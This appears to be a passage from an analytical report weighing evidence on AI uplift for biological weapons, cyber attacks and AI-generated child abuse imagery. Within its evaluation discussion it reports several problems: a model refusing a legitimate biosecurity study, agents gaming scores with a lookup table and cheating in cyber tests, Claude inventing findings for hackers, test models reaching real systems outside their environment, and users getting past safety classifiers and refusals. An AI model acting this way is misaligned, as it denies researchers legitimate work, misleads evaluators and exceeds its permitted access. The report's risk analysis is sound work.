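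Testers start with tasks that a model would need to do well to help a novice. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is very unlikely to guide someone through a weapons project, so failing these tests is good evidence that it is safe. Passing them is much weaker evidence of danger, because the novice still needs materials, equipment and skill. Once a model starts to pass, the results no longer reassure the company. A long laboratory trial could settle whether the threat is real, but it may take months, and the company has to decide about the release now.

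The decision to add safeguards then depends on weighing two possible harms. Unnecessary safeguards would inconvenience some biologists, while a dangerous model without safeguards could lead to many deaths. A company can reasonably add safeguards without thinking the model is likely to be dangerous. A company that "could not rule out" that a model gives meaningful help might put the chance at one in three or one in a thousand. It would be wrong to report this statement as a finding that the model can help someone build a weapon.

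The trial by Hong and colleagues used models from the same period, and its results suggest that novices could then achieve less in the lab than written tests implied. The trial doesn't show that the companies made the wrong decision, because they didn't have its results at the time and it could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

By 2026 the doubt had extended from novices to trained scientists. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its newest models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions, including many whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses. The company calls these restrictions a precaution. Like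 the 2025 decisions, they were made because the risk could no longer be confidently ruled out.

The restrictions hinder even safety research. When AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried to include Fable 5 in a study published in October 2026, the model refused to do the task. The safeguards are improving, but they may hinder determined attackers less than they hinder honest researchers. AISI's testers needed ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. They have got past the safeguards of every system they have tested, but a novice would probably take much longer.

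### Biological design models

Biological design models matter here as well as chatbots. These models learn from data such as protein sequences, and can propose new molecules or predict how a change would affect an existing one. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity specialists at first treated the two kinds of AI separately. Chatbots might "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge that only specialists used to have, and design models might "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do things nobody could do before.

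Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, weaken this distinction. A person who could not build or adapt a design model can now ask an agent to do it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in a July 2026 issue brief that an agent and a biological tool together may have abilities that testers would miss if they examined each separately.

Some developers of design models publish a description of their work but keep the code and the trained model private, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that this protection could fail if an agent can rebuild the tool from the description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the study that Fable 5 refused to join, tested four agents on three tools. Each agent got the original training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor,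 and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's scientific paper, but no internet access. Each agent made three attempts under each condition, and the researchers reported scores as a percentage of the original tool's score on a single measure.

Results varied greatly with the complexity of the tool:

- On a private tool for designing molecules, all four agents averaged between 99% and 102%, even when they had only the abstract.
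- On ProteinMPNN, which suggests a sequence for a protein of a given shape, Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% with the abstract and 109.5% with the paper. The weakest agent, Qwen3.8-2.4T, averaged 68% and 77%.
- On RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, no agent clearly succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100%, but it had submitted a table of known protein structures instead of a model that could generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its two best attempts, with proteins that were much less varied in structure than the original tool's.

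An average attempt cost between $13 and $31. A score above 100% does not mean that the agent made a better tool, because the agents were maximising one number, whereas the original developers wanted something useful in general. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tested only selected functions and found moderate evidence that some agents had memorised published code from their training.

The agents were also given the training data, which was a large advantage. An attacker would have a much harder job if the developer kept the data private as well as the code. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that keeping code secret will protect simple tools for long, but weaker reason to think that agents can already rebuild any tool they read about.

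Many other design models are open-weight. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers justify open release by pointing to data filtering, which removes dangerous material before training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on the ESM-2 family of protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins.

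Filtering made the models noticeably worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, and they remained almost as good at other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. But the researchers could restore the lost ability by training the models further on the missing data, which took about $80 of computing time for the largest models.

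Anyone trying to reverse the filtering would still need the right data and enough expertise to use the result. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective", and it may well stop casual misuse, but it is not strong enough to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without it. Access to data made a large difference in this study and the one on rebuilding tools, so controls on the most sensitive biological data may stay effective longer than controls on code or published models, though they would not help much with data that are already public.

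Neither study shows that anyone can make a weapon with these tools. A predicted protein may not work in a test tube, let alone in an organism, so someone still has to make and test it in a laboratory. The tools could reduce the number of failed experiments.

### Recorded cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases from its own platform. The company says it knows of no other company that has publicly shared evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons. It does not name the countries or institutions involved. It says the people were working scientists and does not accuse them of intending harm, so none of the five is a proven case of misuse. The cases show how trained researchers with laboratory access try to use AI for work that could have a peaceful or a military purpose.

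In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier, a program that checks conversations for dangerous content, blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Civilian scientists had apparently written the application, but a military institute was to carry out the work. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for any request that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

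Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. This work might help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain, or help someone create one. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such requests, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that Claude mainly gave clerical help with analysing data and with developing and designing studies.

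The other three cases went largely unblocked. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The proposed research was on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The plan was to weaken a virus, which is a normal step in making vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two more researchers worked on toxins in state-supported programmes with largely medical aims. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of the substances vague in official progress reports. This might be a sign of a weapons programme, or of ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

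Anthropic says the classifiers let most of the toxin work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons. It says the grant application got through because the research had peaceful uses and explicitly aimed to weaken the virus. Classifiers cannot determine a scientist's intentions, and blocking all research on toxins would stop work on painkillers. The company concludes that it should offer its models' most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This conclusion is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic's wish to block customers in unsupported regions and keep records of customers' conversations. Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind the cases.

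The cases are better evidence that scientists wanted AI help than that the help made them more capable. Nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude, and Anthropic thinks those using the weaker models gained little. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says it does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

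Nobody in these five cases appears to have been a novice, although most company and government trials have studied novices and the safeguards of 2025 were aimed mainly at them. A state programme may already have skilled staff, materials and laboratories. A test of whether beginners can grow cells would not show whether AI had saved such a programme a year of work.

### Physical barriers and the cost of waiting

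Sceptics think that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot easily put it into words. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known casualties. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult intended. The trial by Hong and colleagues also supports the sceptics' view. More than nine in ten novices failed to finish the core tasks, with or without AI, even though they did not have to obtain materials illegally or hide from the police.

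This argument is convincing for an untrained person working alone with a chatbot from 2025, but less convincing for trained people, who already have the tacit skill. The FBI concluded, for example, that an American government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The barrier may also fall, because machines can now do some of the manual work that novices find difficult. In laboratory experiments, a liquid-handling robot has assembled DNA by following instructions that an OpenAI model wrote.

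Sceptics also point out that there has been no known AI-assisted biological attack, although hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because such attacks were very rare before AI. Suppose one would normally happen every 50 years and AI has doubled the rate to one every 25. The chance of seeing no attack in three years would fall only from about 94% to 89%. Officials who wait for the number of attacks to show whether AI has raised the risk could therefore wait for decades, or until after a disaster.

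Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). His warning is a reason to prepare, as is the argument that waiting is too dangerous, but neither is a basis for deciding how much preparation is worthwhile.

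Governments can act without waiting for an attack or assuming the worst. They could pay for laboratory trials that use current models, include experienced biologists as well as novices, and have enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. They could also make the physical steps of building a weapon harder, for example by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. Such defences would be useful even if the sceptics are right about AI, because they also work against an attacker who learned everything from books.

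## The evidence on cyber attacks

Cyber attacks are easier to study than biological ones because testers can let a model carry out a whole attack without hurting anyone. They build an imitation company network and see how much of it the model can take over. Investigators can also examine real attacks. In late November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, described a marked rise in attacks that use AI, but found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. A week later AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network without human help. These findings are compatible because the NCSC was describing the tools attackers already have, while AISI was testing the newest models with their safeguards switched off.

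### Helping with one stage or doing the whole job

Attackers who want to rob or disrupt a company first learn about its staff and systems and find a way in. The first computer they reach rarely holds anything valuable, so they move on to more important ones until they have administrator access. They can then steal files, lock them and demand a ransom, or stop machinery. They have to stay unnoticed throughout, or at least finish before the company's security staff can react.

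AI assists with one stage of an attack when a person gives it a single task and uses the result. A model might write a convincing email in a language the criminal doesn't speak, or pick out the most sensitive documents from a stolen archive. AI carries out the whole attack when a person supplies only a target and an aim, and an agent decides every step. Automating the whole attack mainly increases the number of attacks, because a skilled criminal can attend to only a few break-ins at once but can run as many agents as they can pay for.

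A model needs to be far more reliable to complete a whole attack than to complete any single stage. Taking over one of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps. If a model got each step right 95% of the time and had one try at each, it would complete all 32 in about 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would complete them in about 72%. Real agents can retry steps, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain how a modest gain in skill can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

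### Isolated tasks and task length

The simplest government test is a capture-the-flag task. Testers hide a short piece of text in a computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to read it. The UK AI Security Institute uses 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at the apprentice level. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute reported that the best models succeeded 50% of the time, and that one model had, for the first time, solved expert-level tasks, which normally require more than ten years' experience. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% soon afterwards.

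These tasks are quick to mark, but they test one skill at a time and stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend may lack the skill they wanted to measure, although the ability to find such routes is also useful to an attacker.

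AISI's second measure is the length of task a model can complete, based on experts' estimates of how long each task would take a human specialist. AISI calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, and a stricter version uses 80%. The 50% figure rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that in February 2026 AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% version to 4.7 months. Task length almost triples in a year if it doubles every eight months, and grows almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the faster trend.

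The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls these figures inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. The 4.7-month estimate is based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI later found that raising such limits changed the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress. A criminal or state that can pay for more computing than the test allows could therefore get more from the same model than its score suggests.

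### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a network of computers that testers build as a target. Testing on a range comes closest to a real attack because the AI agent has to combine many skills over hours or days. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI showed results for the first three of nine goals in one range. Models increasingly achieved the easiest of the three but seldom achieved the other two.

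Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the range's 32 steps would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result did not show how well it could attack the equipment. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both ranges (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

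The earlier ranges all contained a weak path that AISI had put there for models to find. For Zero Energy, its hardest range, AISI spent five months building a network that followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI then tested three OpenAI models:

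| Reported | Model | Range | Full attacks completed | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
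| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, a way of working that AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

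With so few attempts, the rise from three successes in ten to six could easily be chance. Twelve out of twelve is much stronger evidence of a high success rate, although a model with a true rate of 78% would still manage it about one time in twenty. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out runs that did not finish. These limitations don't cast serious doubt on the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

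### What the test conditions leave out

Three conditions made Zero Energy easier than an attack on a similar real company. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) correctly concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

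Safeguards affect who can use the capability. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with requests designed to get past its restrictions on cyber assistance, and it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A long attack also requires the model to comply with many requests, so getting one answer would fall far short of completing a break-in. The safeguards offer no protection if someone steals the model or trains an equally capable one without them.

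The lack of defenders is a bigger gap in the evidence. In a real company, software may raise an alarm when an account behaves strangely, and staff can then cut off the computer. An agent that isn't penalized for setting off alarms has no incentive to avoid them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested some of the missing skills. The model averaged 100% on isolated tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion had improved much less than the ability to break in. A security team might therefore stop many attacks that would succeed on an unmonitored network.

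Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with the model's perfect record on Zero Energy. The most likely explanation is that the targets differed, since "hardened" has no standard meaning and a company can follow many good practices and still leave a route that attackers can use. The starting access may also have helped, but nobody can say how much until testers repeat the range with the error corrected.

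This ambiguity also affects OpenAI's risk category. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is reasonable evidence for the second condition, but it is a single simulated network and cannot show what a model would do to many real ones.

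### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, so the time open models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how long safeguards can keep a new cyber capability from criminals.

In July 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but The Decoder reports that its refusals were easy to overcome. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, published the same month, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading American closed models.

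AISI describes the delay as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. If the earlier gap of four to seven months held, open models would match Mythos Preview's April performance between August and November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra's between March and June 2027. However, AISI warned that its comparison did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The buffer protects only organisations that use the time. Six months is long enough for a large software company to repair its products, but a hospital may need longer just to find out which of its machines run the affected software.

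### What attackers have done with AI

AI companies have published the most detailed accounts of criminals and states using their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The agent helped to break in, chose which data to take and suggested how much money to demand. Extortion gangs already did all of this, but usually as a team. The same report described a ransomware seller who apparently could not have made working malware without Claude. This is clearer evidence of uplift than the extortion case because AI gave the seller a skill they lacked, although buyers could already get ransomware elsewhere.

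In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The operators chose the targets, built the system that directed the AI agents, and relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Claude apparently let the group work faster and with fewer skilled people, although a capable intelligence service could have run the same campaign without AI.

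Google reported in the same month that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that used a language model to generate commands while it was running. In ordinary malware, the programmer writes the commands in advance. Generating them during an attack could make malware harder for security software to recognise, but Google did not show that this example had achieved anything ordinary malware could not.

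These reports come from companies that benefit when customers believe their models are powerful and their monitoring works. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign included few technical details that outsiders could check. The reports also cover only the companies' own products, so they miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

The NCSC's evidence comes from the victims of attacks. The journalist Alexander Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that organisations in several sectors had been attacked since September with "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs that let AI agents run hacking tools, which security professionals originally developed to test their clients' defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said that none of the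 weaknesses exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in total attacks, because some criminals may have switched tools while attacking as often as before. Early in November, officials had still not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws software makers were discovering. To measure how much harm AI has added, investigators would need to record what it did in each case and judge whether the attacker would have succeeded without it, and the NCSC has published no count of this kind.

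The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, says AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Richard Horne, the agency's head, predicted that AI-enabled attackers would probably exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC is more confident that ransomware attacks using AI-powered malware will target British infrastructure before 2028, which it rates "highly likely", according to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

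In British intelligence vocabulary, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%. The NCSC's forecast is compatible with the National Risk Register's 5–25% for a nationally serious attack, because a less serious attack could also fulfil the forecast, such as a ransomware attack that a water company contained within hours.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

NCSC New Zealand notes in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that AI's ability to find software flaws helps both developers and attackers. A public example of this came in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use.

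Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to examine PHP's code and found two critical flaws, which they reported to its developers. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* describes the emergency fixes that followed on 21 October. The discovery was a success for defenders, since criminals or spies might otherwise have found the flaws first.

However, word of the flaws leaked early. Website owners feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit them before everyone had installed the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

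The case shows that AI can find serious flaws in important software that people have used for decades. It does not show how much AI sped up the attackers, since criminals have long studied new fixes to learn which flaws they repair. The damage stayed limited partly because large organisations were able to restrict their sites for a while. A small online shop might not be able to do that, or even know that it should, so the lack of a disaster does not prove that defenders now have the advantage.

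### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers will gain more from AI than defenders for now. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) explains that Chismon began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An AI agent can help a great deal with a technical problem, but much less with a manager who will not pay to replace an old system or a factory that cannot stop production to install an update. Attackers can also tolerate mistakes. If an agent crashes a victim's server, the gang tries another victim, but a hospital that let an agent change its systems without checking could harm patients.

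Defenders have advantages too. Software makers can examine their own code before they sell it, and one fix can protect millions of customers. Defenders may also get the best models first. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview describes an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, which Anthropic started when it announced the model. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports one result, quoting Horne as saying that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

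The technology writer Drew Breunig argues that if models keep finding flaws for as long as someone pays for the computing, a system is secure only when its defenders have spent more on looking for flaws than its attackers will (summarised in Willison, 2026). This favours defenders of widely used software, who can share the cost, and disadvantages a small company with its own neglected programs. The argument leaves out the cost of repair. At Zero Energy prices, a company could have an agent attack its network for $168 and learn what a criminal would, but fixing what the agent finds could take months and cost far more.

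The evidence so far suggests that AI will help defenders most with well-maintained, widely used software, and attackers most with old or badly managed systems. An overall verdict would hide this difference, and officials would do better to measure it:

| Measurement | Defenders are gaining if | Attackers are gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Time to install a fix, compared with time until attackers use the flaw | Most organisations install it first | Attackers reach most organisations first |
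| Who discovers serious flaws | Developers and researchers find a growing share | Companies increasingly learn of flaws from break-ins |
| Ranges in which defenders have AI too | Agents' success rate falls sharply | It stays high |
| Losses among similar organisations over time | They fall or stay level | They rise, after allowing for better reporting |

The table leaves out the number of fixes because an increase is hard to interpret. A thousand repairs in a month might mean that Linux is getting safer, or that it contained far more flaws than anyone had realised. Governments have begun to study cyber defence in real conditions. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) acknowledges that artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use, and describes work on using advanced models to defend British government systems.

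### From a solved range to expected damage

The expected damage from a type of attack is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the average loss per success. A cyber range measures only the success rate under its own conditions. Suppose that AI agents always succeed on an undefended range, and that criminals use them to attack 1,000 companies in a year. If real security teams stop 90% of the attacks and each success costs £50,000, the total loss is £5 million. If the teams stop only half and each success costs £5 million, the loss is £2.5 billion, even though the range result is the same.

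The number of attempted attacks depends on how many people want to attack, whether they expect to make money and how much they fear arrest. The loss from an attack depends partly on whether the victim has recent backups. A test on one network cannot show how far an attack would spread. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers released through Ukrainian accounting software, reached companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. A few such attacks can cause more damage than thousands of ordinary break-ins, and an AI agent's success rate against a single company is of little use in predicting how often they will happen.

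Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is good evidence that releasing a capable model does not automatically lead to disaster, but weaker evidence about the future, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and criminals need time to adopt new tools.

The simulated networks can also make an attack look harder than it would be. Many small organisations have no security team and much weaker protection than Zero Energy. During tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test environment, including Hugging Face's. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet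 and to install fixes within hours. Companies that can install fixes that quickly will be much harder for the same agents to attack than those that still take weeks.

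## The evidence on AI-generated child sexual abuse material

For AI-generated CSAM, hotlines count images, companies file reports and children describe what has happened to them, but hardly anyone may legally test what a model can produce. The evidence on cyber attacks is almost the reverse, since testers can measure how well a model hacks but there are few counts of the damage that AI-assisted attacks do. The harm to children from AI-generated CSAM is well documented, but its scale is not, because the published figures count different things and some of the largest include material that AI did not make.

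### Real children, known victims and invented children

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reviews the known and possible harms of this material. It explains that children whose photographs are altered report humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over how others see them, even though they may never have met the person who altered the image.

The person responsible is often another pupil. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds and removes abuse images, describes several cases in *Harm without limits* (2026). In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the images. In South Korea in 2024, networks of users circulated thousands of fake sexual images of people at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80% of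 those arrested were teenagers.

Altered images also help extortionists. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child exploitation from American technology companies, describes how they are used in *Generative AI (GAI)*. When a child refuses to send a nude picture, the offender fakes one and threatens to publish it unless the child sends real pictures or money. Never sharing intimate images is still good advice for children, but it no longer protects them completely.

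Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images that the IWF assessed in 2025, but boys made 95% of the extortion reports in the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, which covers extortion with or without AI. Data on images alone would therefore understate the danger to boys.

Offenders also use AI to make new images of children whom an abuser has already photographed or filmed. The IWF calls one of these victims Olivia. A man she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and his pictures of her spread widely online. She is now in her twenties, and offenders still use AI to show her in scenes of abuse that never took place. Even when police rescue a child and imprison the abuser, they cannot stop strangers from making new images of her.

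Wholly synthetic images may do their most direct harm to real children, because investigators who have to work out whether the child in a realistic image exists and is in danger have less time to help real victims. AI editing can also remove the background details that police use to locate a child. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that submitted the material had labelled only about 11,000. Some of that gap may come from sensible caution, since wrongly labelling a photograph as synthetic could delay a rescue.

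The boundary between real and synthetic images is not always clear. Researchers have found links to abuse photographs in a widely used set of training data, so photographs of real victims may have contributed to a synthetic image that resembles none of them. The IWF has also found subscription sites that sell synthetic images, and some offenders talk about using them to introduce other people to photographs of real abuse.

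### Whether synthetic images lead to contact abuse

People disagree about whether wholly synthetic images make contact abuse (the sexual abuse of a child in person) more or less likely, and the evidence on both sides is weak.

Some people suggest that AI-generated images could reduce harm by giving people who are attracted to children an outlet that involves no child. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri explored a version of this idea in 2018, before modern image generators existed. Some population-level support comes from a 2011 study led by Milton Diamond, which found that reported child sexual abuse in the Czech Republic fell after pornography, including images of children, became easier to obtain. But communism was ending at the time and much else in the country was changing, so the study cannot show that the images caused the fall.

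The opposing argument is that the images strengthen a sexual interest in children, make abuse seem normal and weaken the inhibitions of people who would otherwise not offend. *Harm without limits* cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children of people who used CSAM on the dark web. Of 5,171 respondents, 44% said that viewing the material had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact afterwards. A later analysis of such users found that more frequent viewers were more likely to have sought contact.

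These answers are alarming, but they don't establish that the images caused the behaviour. The respondents chose to take part, nobody could check their answers, and the survey had no comparison group. Someone who already wants to abuse a child may also look at more images, which would produce the same pattern. The survey also predates the spread of AI image generators.

Studies of convicted offenders are more mixed. A 2011 review by the psychologist Michael Seto and colleagues found that about one in eight men convicted of online offences had an earlier contact offence on record. In the smaller studies that asked the men, about half admitted to one. But only around 2% committed a new contact offence that came to official attention during follow-ups of up to six years. Many offences never reach the police, so the true figure is probably higher. None of these men had used only synthetic images.

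Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the harm-reduction argument and say that a claim of harmlessness needs extraordinary evidence. That is a reasonable standard for anyone who wants to permit the material, but the claim that synthetic images cause contact abuse needs good evidence too. So far it rests mainly on theory and on research into photographs of real abuse. The IWF has better support for saying that nobody has shown a protective effect than for saying that the images increase the risk of contact offending. A controlled trial would be unethical everywhere and illegal in many countries, so better evidence will probably come from following known offenders over time.

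There would still be a case against synthetic images even if they had no effect on contact abuse, because they burden investigators and real victims' pictures are used in training. Ó Ciardha and colleagues do not rule out research into whether some carefully controlled material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM and not based on real children, could help certain people avoid offending.

### What the published figures count

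IWF analysts search for CSAM online and assess material that the public reports. They count an AI-generated image in their main total only if it is realistic enough for British law to treat it like a photograph. Cartoons and other unrealistic images go into a separate, much smaller total. NCMEC mainly counts reports to its CyberTipline, which American companies must use when they become aware of suspected CSAM on their services. Surveys count children who say something has happened to them.

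| Who counts | What they count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | Still images | January–June 2026 | 6,310 |
| IWF | Still images | 2025 | 4,586 |
| IWF | Videos | 2025 | 3,443 |
| NCMEC | Reports with any link to generative AI | 2025 | 1.5 million |
| NCMEC | Reports of possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-generated CSAM | 2025 | Over 182,000 |
| NCMEC | Images and videos that its staff categorised as AI-generated | 2023–2025 | Over 158,000 |
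| NCMEC | Identified victims | 2024–2025 | Over 275 |

The last figure is the smallest and in some ways the most solid, because each unit is a child whose identity somebody has established. Many of the offenders were people in the child's life. It is also certain to be far too low as an estimate of all victims. (NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives the same number for the period since 2023.)

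AI-generated images are still a small part of the problem, making up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF analysts recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true share may be higher, since IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* warns that analysts may increasingly mistake AI images for photographs. In some cases they can tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. Analysts also cannot see material that offenders keep on their own computers or exchange through encrypted services.

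### Where the 40% rise comes from

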